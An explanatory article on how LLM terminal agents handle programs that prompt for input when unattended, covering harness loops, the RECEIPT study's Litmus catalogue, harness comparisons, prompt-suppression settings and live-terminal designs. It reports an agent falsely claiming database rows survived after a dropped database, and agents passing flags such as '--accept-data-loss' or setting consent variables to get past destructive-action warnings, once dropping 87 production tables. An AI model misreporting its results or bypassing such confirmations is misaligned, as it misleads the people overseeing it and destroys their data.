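# Running LLM agents without human interaction: when a live terminal helps and when it gets in the way

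## What makes a run unattended, and where does the software still expect a person?

In a large language model (LLM) agent, the model writes out an action, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result before writing the next action. Many agents act through the command line, a text interface where programmers type commands to install packages, run tests and restart servers. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, covers an agent only if it makes progress mainly by running commands and reading their output, so a chat assistant that only opens in a command-line window does not qualify.

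A run is unattended if no person answers the agent's questions, approves risky steps or corrects its mistakes between the start and the end. In everyday use, a person sits at the keyboard and does these things while the agent works. The length of the run doesn't matter, so a six-hour session is still attended if a developer approves a single deletion, and a ten-second agent call made by a script is unattended. A person still writes the task beforehand and may read the result afterward.

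### The agent loop

The harness is the software that connects the model to the machine. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that the harness runs in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a request to run `ls`, which lists the files in a directory, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. If the reply is a plain message to the user, the loop ends.

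Anthropic's documentation for its agent, Claude Code, gives an example in which a user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model first runs the test suite, which shows three failures. On the second pass it reads the source file and the test file, and on the third it edits the source and reruns the tests, which now pass. The fourth reply contains only text, reporting that the bug is fixed, so the loop stops. A developer can cap the number of passes, and a cap of two would have ended this run before the edit. Anthropic calls each pass a turn, but Bolin uses "turn" for everything between the user's request and the final message, so their turn counts are not comparable.

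The model's only information about the machine is the text that the harness returns. In this plain form of the loop, the model does nothing while a command runs, because the harness waits for the output before querying it again. A person would notice after a minute or two that the screen had frozen, but the model can't detect a stuck command unless the harness stops it or returns early with whatever output exists.

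### Terminal, shell and harness

Bin and colleagues separate several layers that people often lump together when they call the whole window a "terminal". The terminal itself carries text in and out. The shell, such as Bash, is a program that interprets commands and starts the other programs they name. The runtime, where the commands take effect, consists of files, running processes and permissions. The harness is outside all of these and passes text between them and the model.

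A person needs a terminal to reach a shell, but a harness can start a process without one, give it a single command, collect the output and let the process end. Such a one-shot command leaves no shell session behind. The alternative is a live terminal, which stays open between the agent's steps so that the agent can type into it and read its screen. The difference matters little for `ls`, but it matters a good deal when a program stops to wait for input.

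### What happens at "Continue? [y/n]"

Take a three-line script, `clean-logs`, that deletes old log files:

```
printf 'Delete old logs. Continue? [y/n] '
read answer
if [ "$answer" = y ]; then rm logs/*.old; fi
```

The first line prints the question, the second reads one line of reply, and the third deletes the files if the reply was `y`. The reply comes from standard input, one of three streams that every Unix program has when it starts. The others are standard output, for results, and standard error, for diagnostics. All three usually lead to the user's terminal, but the parent process can connect them to files or other devices instead, according to the Linux manual page *stdin(3)*. When an agent runs the script, the harness sets up the streams, directly or through a shell that it starts.

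If the harness closes the input, the `read` line gets "end of file", the signal that no more input will come. The variable `answer` stays empty, the test on the third line fails, and the script ends at once without deleting the logs. If the author had written the test to delete the logs unless the reply was `n`, the script would have deleted them.

When the script ends, it returns an exit status, a number from 0 to 255, where 0 means success. GNU's *3.7.5 Exit Status*, a page of the Bash manual, explains that this convention leaves one way to report success and many to report different failures, such as 127 for a command that Bash could not find. `clean-logs` returns 0 here because Bash counts an `if` whose condition is false as a success. The model therefore receives the text of a question and a status that means success, though the script deleted nothing. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues,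 2026), a study of how agents' commands behave when no one answers them, calls this a false return.

If the harness leaves the input open and nobody types, the script waits at `read`. From outside, this input wait can look much like a long computation that prints nothing. If the model's command already contains the answer, as in `echo y | ./clean-logs`, the script reads the `y` and proceeds, but the model has to predict the question before it runs the script.

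To answer a question after seeing it, the agent needs a way to type. Unix systems provide this through the pseudo-terminal, which the Linux man-pages' *pty(7)* defines as a pair of linked virtual devices. One end behaves exactly like an ordinary terminal for the program connected to it. Another program writes to the other end, and the first program receives that input as though someone had typed it. Sending the Control-C character even interrupts the first program. Remote login through `ssh` depends on pseudo-terminals, and so does `expect`, a tool for scripting interactions with other programs.

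A terminal multiplexer manages several pseudo-terminals at once. The one most familiar to agent builders is tmux. According to OpenBSD's *tmux* manual, its sessions keep running in the background after a user detaches, and the user can attach again later. A harness can use this persistence to give an agent a live terminal. For example, the harness types `./clean-logs` into a session and returns the screen to the model. When the screen shows "Continue? [y/n]", the model replies with `y` and the Enter key, which the harness types into the same session, where the script is still waiting. Terminus 2, the harness that comes with the benchmark Terminal-Bench, works this way.

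### Four places where a person is expected

The script's question is the oldest of the points at which the software may need a person. Long before LLM agents existed, programs asked for confirmations and passphrases or opened an editor for a message, and their developers assumed a person was at the terminal. The program has no information about the agent. As Yang and colleagues point out, what reaches the program depends on the harness, since the agent never interacts with the program directly.

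The harness may also stop to ask for permission before a command starts. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how Codex combines a sandbox, which limits what the agent can touch, with an approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. Claude Code sends the request to the application that hosts the agent and pauses execution until the application answers. Anthropic warns developers that the request can stay pending indefinitely. The person answering can approve the command, change it before it runs, or refuse it with an explanation that the model reads. Permission modes can replace some of this human input by settling requests by rule or with a second model.

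Permission from the harness allows a command to start but doesn't answer the program's own prompts. If a developer allows `./clean-logs` to run, the script will still display its "Continue?" prompt. Similarly, if an operator turns off every permission prompt before going home, that doesn't supply the password for a `git` command that requires one.

A request for clarification is a question about the task itself, such as which database a new project should use or which of two reasonable designs the user had in mind. With Claude Code's AskUserQuestion tool, the model asks one to four multiple-choice questions and waits for the answers. In the loop that Bolin describes, the model can instead ask a follow-up question in its final message. The turn then ends, as it would if the work were finished, rather than pausing for an answer. A script that checks only whether the turn is over therefore cannot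 distinguish a question from finished work.

The last place where the software expects a person is the easiest to overlook, because no question appears on screen. Someone has to notice that the agent has stalled or stopped, then type the next instruction. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes a user who asks for a "like" button. The agent edits the code, runs the tests and returns something that appears to work, and the user checks it and writes the next prompt. An outer loop, which is a script or service that restarts or re-prompts the agent until a stopping condition is met, can take over part of that checking and prompting. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said "My job is to write loops" at a conference, in a remark quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What is loop engineering*.

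### Two meanings of "interactive"

Writers on agents use "interactive" in two senses, which causes confusion. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark built from recordings of real terminal sessions, describes agents that work autonomously within "interactive CLI environments" (CLI stands for command-line interface), where the agent interacts with programs. Anthropic and OpenAI use "non-interactive mode" in their documentation to mean that the agent runs without its usual interface for a person. The term does not specify whether the agent can type into a program that is waiting for input.

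Whether a person can talk to the agent is separate from whether the agent can type into the programs it starts. Yang and colleagues examined how eight harnesses launch a shell command on Linux. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode closed the command's input even when the harness itself was running in a terminal. So a developer may be chatting with the agent while a program the agent started reads end of file and gets no answer from either of them. When Terminus 2 runs on a benchmark, the agent can type into any program but has nobody to talk to.

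The remaining combinations also exist. Several users can attach to one tmux session, so a person could watch an agent's live terminal and type into it. A nightly job whose harness closes the input of every command has no interaction of either kind. The arrangement in mini-SWE-agent, another of the eight, fits neither meaning well. It connects commands to the user's own terminal, so a person at the keyboard can answer the program directly, without going through the model.

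### Headless mode and what people use it for

Headless mode starts an agent from a script, with no interface through which the harness could ask a person anything. Anthropic used the term in earlier documentation for Claude Code and now mostly writes "non-interactive mode". The command is `claude -p` for Claude Code and `codex exec` for Codex, and both run the agent as an ordinary command-line program. OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* explains that `codex exec` takes the task as an argument, accepts piped text as extra context, sends its progress to standard error and prints only the final message to standard output. Claude Code returns an exit status of 0 if the run succeeds and another number if it fails, so the calling script can branch on the result. The agent's harness is a child process of the script that started it and the parent of the commands it runs, so the conventions about input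 and exit status apply at both levels.

A headless run has no interface of its own, but it can still be attended. For example, a host application can receive permission requests from a `claude -p` run, and a person can answer them there. Anthropic therefore provides a separate setting, `--permission-prompts none`, for jobs where nobody is available. With this setting, Claude Code refuses any request that would have gone to a person, unless an automatic check allows it, and tells the model not to retry. It also removes the tools that need a human answer, including AskUserQuestion. An interactive session can also be unattended, such as when a developer leaves an ordinary chat window running overnight and nobody touches it.

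Benchmarks are the most standardized use of unattended runs. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes how Terminal-Bench was used to test the language model of that name. In each task, the agent gets a terminal in a prepared state and a written goal. It issues commands inside a sandbox, reading the output and error messages after each, and the score is the share of tasks it completes. The agent has to work alone because human help would distort the score. Researchers also leave agents running overnight for a more practical reason, so that the agent can start an experiment, read the result and start the next while they sleep.

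Software maintenance suits unattended runs because much of it recurs. OpenAI suggests `codex exec` for scheduled jobs and for continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of each change to a codebase. In one of its examples, Codex starts whenever the tests fail and proposes a repair, which a separate job then submits for review. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a larger setup. Five times a day, a small computer without a screen starts a headless Claude Code session, which works through failing tests, review comments and open issues in eight code repositories. The agents submit their changes under an account that cannot approve or merge them, and Holloran reviews and merges them afterwards. When a decision is Holloran's to make, the session writes the question to a file and marks the task as blocked.

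## What happens when a program asks a question and nobody answers?

In `clean-logs`, the lack of an answer did no harm because the script left the old files alone. Yang and colleagues wrote a test script that destroys data if it gets no answer. The agent has to run a migration, a change to a database's structure, that adds a column and keeps the three existing rows. The script asks nothing in the ordinary version of the task, but in the test version an extra column makes it ask whether to drop and rebuild the database. The right answer is `n`, because rebuilding would lose the rows.

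If the harness has closed the input, the script reads end of file and defaults to rebuilding, so it drops the database and returns 0. The result does not show whether the script read a reply or end of file. In the run that Yang and colleagues describe, the agent reported that the rows "are still present". The command was a false return, and the agent's report was a false success, which is a claim to have finished that fails a check of the final state.

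If the harness instead gives the script a pseudo-terminal and nobody types, the script asks its question and waits for an answer. After 30 seconds the harness kills the command, leaving the rows intact but the new column missing. The model then has to work out what went wrong from a command that timed out. It may wait or try again, and in tests of this kind an unanswered question at a terminal multiplied token use by 2.9.

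### Litmus: 158 commands that ask

To find out how other programs behave, Yang and colleagues built a catalogue called Litmus. It contains 158 invocations of 77 programs, where an invocation is a program run with particular options. They chose invocations that open a prompt, an editor or a pager (a program that shows long text one screen at a time). Of these, 123 ran on Ubuntu Linux, 33 on Windows and 2 in the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

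Each invocation ran three times with closed input, three times with an open pipe that nobody wrote to, and, on Linux, three times at a pseudo-terminal where nobody typed. Each run had an eight-second limit. A separate test then checked whether the requested action had happened, so a program could not pass just by returning 0. The counts below include only outcomes that were the same in all three runs.

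| Outcome without a reply | Closed input | Open pipe | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangs until the limit | 14 | 101 | 123 |
| Fails with a non-zero status | 81 | 35 | 0 |
| Returns 0 but skips the action | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Acts without the confirmation | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Completes unaffected | 31 | 13 | 2 |
| Total | 156 | 157 | 125 |

The totals differ because the Windows invocations were not tested with a terminal, one GitHub login command contacts the real site when it has no terminal, and one run with closed input gave no valid outcome.

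At a terminal, almost all the invocations wait for an answer. With closed input, a little over half fail with a non-zero status, which is the most useful result for an agent because the model can read it and try something else. Only 14 of the 156 hang with closed input, including five that open editors and four that prompt for credentials. CLI Agent Spec's *Interactivity & TTY Requirements*, a guide for developers whose command-line tools agents will use, is more pessimistic and warns that any command needing a terminal or user input will hang indefinitely. It also explains that a program can still block by opening `/dev/tty`, the system's name for the terminal a process belongs to, and reading from there, whatever the harness has done to standard input.

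The 18 false returns come mostly from confirmations (10) and menus (5). `docker system prune`, which normally clears out unused containers and other leftovers, removes nothing. `rm -i` and `rm -I`, which ask before deleting, leave the files in place, and `find -ok` and `tar -w` skip every entry. All of these commands treat a missing answer as a refusal. No data disappears at that moment, but an agent trying to free disk space will continue as if it had succeeded.

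The 12 invocations that act without confirmation are more worrying, because the program proceeds as if someone had agreed. For example, `ssh-keygen`, which creates the key files people use to log in to servers, writes a key with an empty passphrase. The agent gets the working key it asked for, but anyone who copies the file can use it.

The 18 false returns make up 11.5% of the 156 invocations, but the catalogue covers only commands chosen because they ask questions, which excludes everyday ones like `ls` and `grep`. The share also depends on the mix of commands. Pagers and interpreters, such as the prompt that `python` opens, mostly finish normally when the input is closed. Without those 34 invocations, the share would be 17 of 122, or about 14%. The percentage is good evidence that closing the input doesn't make commands safe, but it can't be used to estimate how many false returns an agent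 would get in a day.

### What input the harnesses provide

An agent's harness determines which column of the Litmus results applies to it. Yang and colleagues compared eight harnesses, replacing the language model with a scripted server so that no model's choices affected the commands.

| Harness | Command's input if the harness runs in a terminal | Command's input if no terminal is attached |
|---|---|---|
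| Claude Code | closed | closed |
| Codex CLI | closed | closed |
| OpenCode | closed | closed |
| Goose | closed, with the user's terminal still reachable | closed |
| Gemini CLI | a terminal of its own | closed |
| Aider | a terminal of its own | closed |
| mini-SWE-agent | the user's terminal | closed |
| Terminus 2 | a terminal multiplexer | a terminal multiplexer |

A scheduled job or a CI run usually has no terminal, so the last column applies to most unattended runs. Yang and colleagues ran 12 invocations that prompt for input through each of the seven harnesses that close the input, and every invocation failed or returned 0 without waiting. So in headless mode, the usual danger is a false return rather than a frozen command.

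The danger is different when a developer leaves an ordinary session open overnight. *Say hello to a new level of interactivity in Gemini CLI* (Zahavi and Wotherspoon, 2025) explains that Google added a pseudo-terminal to Gemini CLI in October 2025 so that users could answer prompts and edit files without leaving the agent. The user presses Ctrl+F and types into the running program. If the user is away, the program waits until Gemini CLI stops it after 300 seconds without activity. Aider applied no limit in the tests, so a question asked in the evening could still be unanswered the next morning.

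The table also leaves out variation within individual harnesses. Claude Code closes the input of a plain command but supplies an open pipe if the command contains a here-document, a block of text that the shell feeds to a program as input. Yang and colleagues studied the logs of six developers, in which 18.5% of 34,891 Bash calls contained a here-document. Most of these calls don't run a program that prompts for input, but a program that does may get an open pipe, and about two thirds of the Litmus invocations hung under that condition.

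Claude Code also sets the variable `GIT_EDITOR` to `true`, a program that does nothing and returns 0. `git rebase -i`, which rewrites a series of commits, normally opens an editor so that a person can review the plan. With this setting, the "editor" closes at once and Git carries out the plan as it stands. In the test, it merged one commit into another and returned status 0. The setting prevents a hang, but it also skips the review that `-i` is meant to provide.

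### How often agents meet a question

Agents' commands rarely wait for input. Yang and colleagues searched 89,047 public trajectories (step-by-step records of agent runs) from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and two software repair benchmarks, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench Verified. They found 1,345 calls that waited for input. Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified alone account for about 2.4 million shell calls, so fewer than 6 calls in 10,000 waited. If waits were spread evenly, an agent that runs a thousand commands a night would have one roughly every other night.

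A single question accounts for 339 of the 1,345 waits. It comes from Corepack, a helper included with the JavaScript runtime Node.js, which asks for confirmation before downloading the package manager pnpm. Git accounts for another 127 waits, when it prompts for a password, a username or confirmation of a server's identity, or waits for a keypress in its pager. An agent that works on JavaScript projects may therefore encounter far more waits than average, while one that edits Python files may encounter none.

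The count also misses some unanswered questions, because a harness that closes the input turns most potential waits into failures or false returns, which are not recorded as waits. The developers' logs, which come from interactive Claude Code sessions, have the same limitation. In those logs, the harness ended only 81 of 52,953 shell calls at a time limit, and at least 27 of the 81 were loops the agent had written to wait for a build or another unfinished job.

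Yang and colleagues replayed 123 waits from 39 Terminal-Bench tasks to see what closing the input would have done. Each replay ran in the task's own container, after the commands that had preceded the wait in the original run. Only 70 waited again, which suggests that whether a program asks a question can depend heavily on the exact state of the machine. Closing the input ended all 70; 29 returned a non-zero status and 41 returned 0.

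Twelve of the 41 had not done the command's work. Six had a different problem: they printed a failure that a pipe in the command line then masked. In a command such as `install | tail`, Bash by default reports only the status of the last program, so if `tail` successfully displays an error message, the whole line returns 0. The model can still read the message. The 12 false returns are 17% of the recurring waits, a somewhat higher share than in Litmus, but 70 cases from 28 tasks are too few to draw much from the difference.

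The replay probably understates the possible damage. None of those 28 tasks had a confirmation prompt for the action the task was about, so none resembled the migration script. Benchmark tasks mostly trigger questions during steps leading up to the main action. But when someone asks an agent to rotate keys or clean up a production server, the requested action is itself one that programs often ask the user to confirm.

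### Stopping the question from being asked

Administrators who look after many machines had this problem long before agents did. The Debian Handbook's *Automatic Upgrades* works through a package upgrade on Debian Linux, in which questions can come from four places:

- APT, which fetches the packages, asks whether to go ahead. The option `-y` makes it assume "yes".
- dpkg, which installs them, asks before it replaces a configuration file. Two further options, `--force-confdef` and `--force-confold`, settle this.
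- debconf, which collects settings for packages, asks for those settings. Setting the variable `DEBIAN_FRONTEND` to `noninteractive` turns its questions off.
- The packages' own scripts may ask anything at all, and no standard setting covers them.

Adding `-y` handles only the first. For the scripts, the Handbook suggests closing the input or sending it endless empty lines, but warns that neither is completely reliable. Both usually work because most scripts use the default when they get no reply. The migration script does this too, but its default is destructive.

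The default answer can be wrong even in a well-designed system. Debian's *debconf* ranks questions by importance, and according to its manual page, "high" priority questions are those with no reasonable default. The `noninteractive` setting still uses the default for every question, so an administrator who needs other answers has to store them in debconf's database beforehand.

When a program runs unattended, it is often better for it to fail than to wait for an answer. In *prompt*, the 2014 change that added the variable `GIT_TERMINAL_PROMPT` to Git, King wrote that nobody would see the question in an automated system and the process would hang forever. Git already failed if it had no terminal to ask on, but a batch job started over `ssh` may have a terminal that its user doesn't know about. With the variable set to 0, Git stops with an error that includes the words "terminal prompts disabled",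 which gives the model more information than a timeout would.

Git's manual and OpenBSD's *ssh config.5* describe several settings of this sort, and each covers a narrow set of questions.

| Setting | Effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `GIT_TERMINAL_PROMPT=0` | Git fails instead of asking for a password or user name | editors, pagers, and questions from `ssh` |
| `GIT_ASKPASS` | Git gets the password from a program named here | somebody has to provide that program |
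| `GIT_EDITOR=true` | Git accepts the text or plan as it stands | nobody has reviewed the text |
| `GIT_PAGER=cat` | Git prints long output without a pager | pagers that other programs start |
| `BatchMode yes` for `ssh` | `ssh` asks for no password and no confirmation of a server's key | questions from programs on the remote machine |
| `CI=true` | some programs behave as they would in an automatic build | programs that never check the variable |

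None of the eight harnesses set `CI` or `DEBIAN_FRONTEND`. Yang and colleagues applied all eight environment settings that the harnesses do use to the 70 recurring waits, and the settings prevented 30 of them. Such settings are easy to add and worth having, but more than half of the waits still occurred.

The remaining way to prevent hangs is to warn the model about interactive commands. *EnvPilot* (2026), a study of an agent that sets up software environments, includes a prompt telling the model that its environment does not support interactive session commands. In a Cursor forum thread, *The cursor agent doesn't support "interactive" commands*, a user complains that the coding agent hangs at y/n questions even with automatic approval switched on. The reply recommends a standing rule to prefer non-interactive commands and wrap each one in a 60-second timeout. The timeout is there because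 the model will sometimes fail to recognize an interactive command before running it.

### Predicting a wait from the command

To test how well that can be done, Yang and colleagues built a second collection, WaitAtlas, with 4,855 commands from 1,151 programs, of which 972 wait for input. They tested the predictors on 267 commands from program families absent from the training data. Of these, 14 waited when run with an open pipe and 32 when run at a terminal. The predictors were a set of rules, a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier), a small language model trained on the task, and Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model with no special training.

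The score was average precision. Each predictor ranks the commands from most to least likely to wait. For each command that does wait, precision is the share of true waits among the commands ranked at or above it, and the score is the mean of these values. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the proportion of waits in the test, here 0.05 for pipes and 0.12 for terminals.

Qwen2.5-32B did best, with 0.477 for pipes and 0.395 for terminals. These scores are much better than chance but far too weak to rely on, because a harness that acted on such a ranking would miss many waits or raise many false alarms. The rules did worse, catching only 25.3% of 434 real waits from Terminal-Bench and none of the 178 in programs that WaitAtlas did not contain.

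The test had only 14 pipe waits, so the exact scores could easily shift. Qwen2.5-32B is also an old model, and a stronger one would probably know more programs. But the command alone doesn't always show whether a program will wait for input. The migration script runs silently or asks about a rebuild depending on a column. If an administrator has made `rm` an alias for `rm -i`, a model that types `rm` gets a confirmation prompt. The CLI Agent Spec gives the example of a deployment tool that runs silently if it finds a configuration file and otherwise opens a setup wizard. `git log` may open a pager only if its output is taller than the screen.

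A program may also wait for input without displaying a prompt. CLI Agent Spec's *Stdin Consumption Deadlock* describes tools that read from standard input when the user leaves out an argument. For example, a `delete` command run without an identifier waits for a list of identifiers and displays nothing on the screen. Yang and colleagues conclude that a harness needs to detect waits while the program runs.

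### When the answer is always yes

Someone who can't predict a program's questions can still answer them all in advance. The Unix program `yes` prints `y` on line after line until something stops it, and its output can go straight into another program. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that automatically puts `yes |` in front of `npm init` and `npx`, two common JavaScript commands. This works for a question like "OK to proceed?" but less well for `npm init`, which asks for values such as a package name and would receive `y`. The Debian Handbook uses `yes ''`, which sends empty lines and so accepts the defaults. Either version would have let the migration script destroy the rows.

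Piped answers also fail to reach some programs. In another Cursor forum thread, *Cursor cant deal with drizzle db:generate?*, a user describes a prompt from Drizzle, a database toolkit, that two different agents could not answer through a pipe. Both tried to work around it by generating an empty migration file and filling in the code by hand. The workaround failed because Drizzle's `migrate` command didn't execute the file, which the user suspected might be a bug in Drizzle.

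A flag that accepts everything keeps a program from waiting for an answer, but it also removes the chance to heed a warning. In *Antigravity Issue*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users of the coding tool Antigravity report that the agent freezes after they approve a command. One example is `prisma db push`, which changes a database to match the structure described in a project's code. A reply suggests a wrapper script that adds `--accept-data-loss` to every Prisma command, and advises users to tell the agent to always use it. The wrapper might well stop the freeze, but it would also remove the warning before Prisma deletes data, in every project that uses the wrapper and on whatever database the project points to.

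Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, calls such flags "blank cheques" because whoever adds one agrees to a loss without knowing what it will be. Prisma's error messages made matters worse by naming the flag that would get past the warning, and an agent trying to get an exit status of 0 does what the message suggests. Madden cites a case in which a request to change one field ended with 87 dropped tables because the project's settings pointed at the production database. The article appeared on Prisma's blog to promote a new version, which may partly explain why Madden blames such losses on tools and not on agents. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process that has the database's credentials from connecting directly and running any command.

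In August 2025, Prisma (2025) announced a version that recognizes when Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI or certain other agents are running it. If one of them tries `prisma migrate reset --force`, which wipes the database without the usual confirmation, the tool blocks the command. According to Prisma's *reset* documentation page, the agent must then explain the danger and ask the user for explicit consent. If the user consents, the agent records this in an environment variable and runs the command again. Nobody can give that consent in an unattended run, so the safe result is that the reset doesn't happen. But the agent can set the variable at any time, so the protection works only if the model follows the message's instructions.

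The second remedy, in Prisma 8, limits what a "yes" can approve. There is no reset command. If a script runs `db update` without `-y` and the change would destroy data, the command refuses and lists the exact operations, such as dropping a particular column. The migration script, by contrast, used a default and didn't explain what "yes" would mean. The `-y` flag accepts only the operations in the current plan, but an agent can still approve the wrong plan, and if it includes `-y` in its first attempt, it may never read the list.

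## When does an agent need a live terminal, and when are separate commands enough?

The flags, settings and piped answers described so far all set an answer before the program prompts for it. An agent with a live terminal can read the prompt before answering. It can also operate a debugger or a text editor, which needs repeated input. Even so, many harnesses don't use a live terminal and instead start a new process for every command.

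Two research agents, Terminus and mini-SWE-agent, take these designs to their extremes. Terminus comes from the team behind the Terminal-Bench benchmark, and mini-SWE-agent comes from the team behind the SWE-bench benchmark.

### Terminus types into one session

Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025) presents the Terminus agent as a research tool for comparing language models. Its developers, Mike Merrill and Alex Shaw, found existing agents unsuitable for this. Some stopped to ask for approval or could run only commands on an approved list, and Claude Code worked only with Anthropic's models. Many agents also ran inside the environment they were working on, where a broken network could disable them. Terminus runs outside that environment as a separate process, works with almost any model and never asks the user for input.

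Terminus has one tool, a tmux session that it sends keystrokes to. To write a file, the model can `echo` text into it or open `vim` and type. It can also scroll, move through a menu with the arrow keys, or start a second shell inside the first. Merrill and Shaw warn that an agent with so few restrictions is unsuitable wherever it could do irreparable damage. The current version, Terminus 2, keeps this design, and *Terminus-2*, in the documentation for Harbor, the framework that runs Terminal-Bench, recommends it only for sandboxes.

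Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, reproduce the prompt that Terminus 2 gives the model. At each step the model receives the latest terminal output and replies with an analysis, a plan and a list of commands. Each command consists of keystrokes and a duration in seconds. To compile a program, the model might send this:

```
{"keystrokes": "make\n", "duration": 30.0}
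```

The harness types `make`, presses Enter (the `\n`), waits 30 seconds and returns the terminal output. If the shell's prompt has reappeared, the build is over. If not, the model can send empty keystrokes to wait longer, or `C-c` to interrupt the build. The screen doesn't normally show an exit status, so the model has to type `echo $?` to see it.

The model therefore has to guess how long each command will take. The prompt suggests waiting 0.1 seconds for `cd` and 1 second for a small compilation, and forbids waits of more than 60 seconds. It recommends short waits because the model can always wait again, though each extra look at the screen requires another model call.

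### mini-SWE-agent starts a process for each action

mini-SWE-agent has no session to type into. The project page, mini-SWE-agent's *Nano SWE Agent*, describes an agent class of about 100 lines of Python, with Bash as the only tool. *You don't need long context* (2026), a study that uses the harness, explains that the model issues one Bash action at a time. The output, the return code and any execution error then go into the conversation. The same build would look like this:

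```
cd /app && make
```

When each command runs separately, the harness starts a new process, waits for it to end and returns the result. The operating system reports when the process ends and with what status, so the model never has to judge from a screen whether a build has finished. The working directory and any variables are lost when the process ends, so the next command has to repeat any setup it needs, such as `cd /app`.

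But the compiled files remain on the disk, and for most work that is the state that matters. Bin and colleagues similarly argue that terminal agents in general don't need a persistent pseudo-terminal as long as the results of their commands advance the task.

mini-SWE-agent's *FAQ* gives three reasons for avoiding a shared shell:

- It is hard to know when a command has ended. The harness pastes text into the shell and presses Enter, but nothing tells it when to stop reading. The developers tried watching process IDs and waiting for the shell's prompt to return, and found every such method flaky.
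- A bad command can kill the session. A stray `exit` is enough.
- Interrupting a command can disturb the shell itself and garble the output of later commands.

The FAQ says that running each action as a separate process "avoids so many issues". The working directory doesn't carry over between actions, but the FAQ says the model can put `cd` or `export` in front of each one, which some models, including Claude, do without being told. Separate processes also let a developer move the agent into a container by replacing one function call with `docker exec`.

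The main drawback of separate commands is that the model sees no output while a command runs. In the version that Yang and colleagues tested, mini-SWE-agent killed commands after 30 seconds. A 31-second build would fail there unless the developer raised the limit or the model ran the build in the background and read a log file afterward. Terminus 2 would leave the build running and check the terminal again.

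### Designs in between

Most products fall between these two. A persistent shell keeps the working directory and variables from one call to the next but still tries to return each command's output as a separate result. *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes a framework for building agents in which, after `cd /data`, a later `pwd` returns `/data`, and a variable set with `export` is still available in the next call. The argument for this is that models learned the command line from records of people using it, and a shell that resets its directory behaves differently from the shells in those records. That is plausible, though the habit of adding `cd` to every action suggests that current models adapt easily enough.

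A persistent shell again makes it hard to tell when a command has ended. In a Cursor forum thread, *Terminal Command Tool Prematurely Reports Completion*, a user complains that completion detection sometimes triggers too early and sometimes not at all, depending on the shell, and that the editor often interrupts commands that take more than five seconds. This is one person's account of one product, but it closely matches the trouble mini-SWE-agent's developers had.

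The harness can spare the model from repeating `cd` by supplying the same working directory with every call, which is simpler than keeping a shell alive. The sample code in OpenAI's *Local shell* starts a separate process for each call and accepts the working directory, environment variables and time limit as arguments.

Other harnesses hand control back to the model while the command is still running. In the Linux tests by Yang and colleagues, the shell tool in Codex CLI returned after 10 seconds, and Claude Code moved a command to the background after 120 seconds. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to code editors, has separate requests for fetching the output so far, waiting for the command to exit, and killing it. Docker's *Shell Tool* runs each call in a fresh shell with a default time limit of 30 seconds, and separate background-job tools handle servers and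 other long-running programs.

Returning early solves the problem of slow commands, but the model can answer a program's question only if the harness keeps the program's input open and offers a way to write to it. A pseudo-terminal alone isn't enough, since Google built the one in Gemini CLI to take keystrokes from the user, not the model. By contrast, *TerminalWorld* describes two earlier frameworks, SWE-agent and OpenHands, as wrapping shell commands in structured tools with a fixed set of actions.

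| Design | What survives between calls | When a call returns | Can the model type into a running program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate commands | files | when the process ends or reaches the limit | no |
| Persistent shell | files, working directory, variables | when the harness decides that the command has ended | only with an extra tool |
| Early return | files and the running program | when the command ends or after a set time | only if its input stays open |
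| Live terminal | everything in the session | after a delay, which the model chooses in Terminus 2 | yes |

### Sorting tasks by what they need

Vendors largely agree on which work suits separate commands. Cursor's *Shell Mode* recommends them for status checks, quick builds, file operations and inspecting the environment, and advises against them for long-running servers, interactive programs and commands that need input. Amazon's service for running agents offers both separate commands and a persistent terminal. AWS's *Shell execution* suggests one-shot commands for automated pipelines and the persistent terminal for debugging.

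More generally, a live terminal is worth having when the state of the work exists only inside a running program and the next input depends on what that program has just displayed. A debugger, for example, holds a paused program in memory, and that program is gone once the debugger exits. If either condition is missing, a script will usually do. Builds, tests and edits leave their results in files, which any later process can read.

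| Work | Need for a live terminal | Scripted substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Builds, tests, edits | none | not needed |
| Servers and file watchers | none | run in the background and write to a log |
| Interpreters such as `python` | low, unless data in memory is slow to rebuild | a script that saves its results to disk |
| Installers without flags | moderate, because questions can vary | prepared answers, or an `expect` script |
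| Remote logins | low for administration | `ssh host 'command'`, with a key for the login |
| Debuggers | high if the fault is hard to reproduce | `gdb -batch` with a file of commands |
| Full-screen programs | high | a batch mode or direct edits to a settings file, if the program allows them |

An agent rarely loses much by using separate commands instead of a live interpreter or remote login. A model can put the lines it would type into a Python session in a file and run that instead. A live session helps when an object takes twenty minutes to load, because the session keeps it in memory, while a script would have to load it again on each run. For remote work, `ssh` can run a quoted command on the other machine and return its exit status, which a model typing into a remote shell would have to request separately.

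Installers that ask questions are harder to automate. An `expect` script waits for a particular question and sends a particular reply, so its author must know the questions in advance. That works if the same product has been installed before. On a first installation, an agent with a live terminal can read each question as it appears, while an agent without one has to run the installer, see where it fails and start again, perhaps with some files already in place.

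To debug a program, the model can write breakpoints and print commands to a file, then have `gdb` run them and exit. If the printed value suggests the bug is elsewhere, the model edits the file and runs the program again from the beginning. This takes a few seconds for a small program that fails the same way every time. But if a server crashes only once in fifty runs, the paused process may be the only evidence of the bug, and restarting destroys it.

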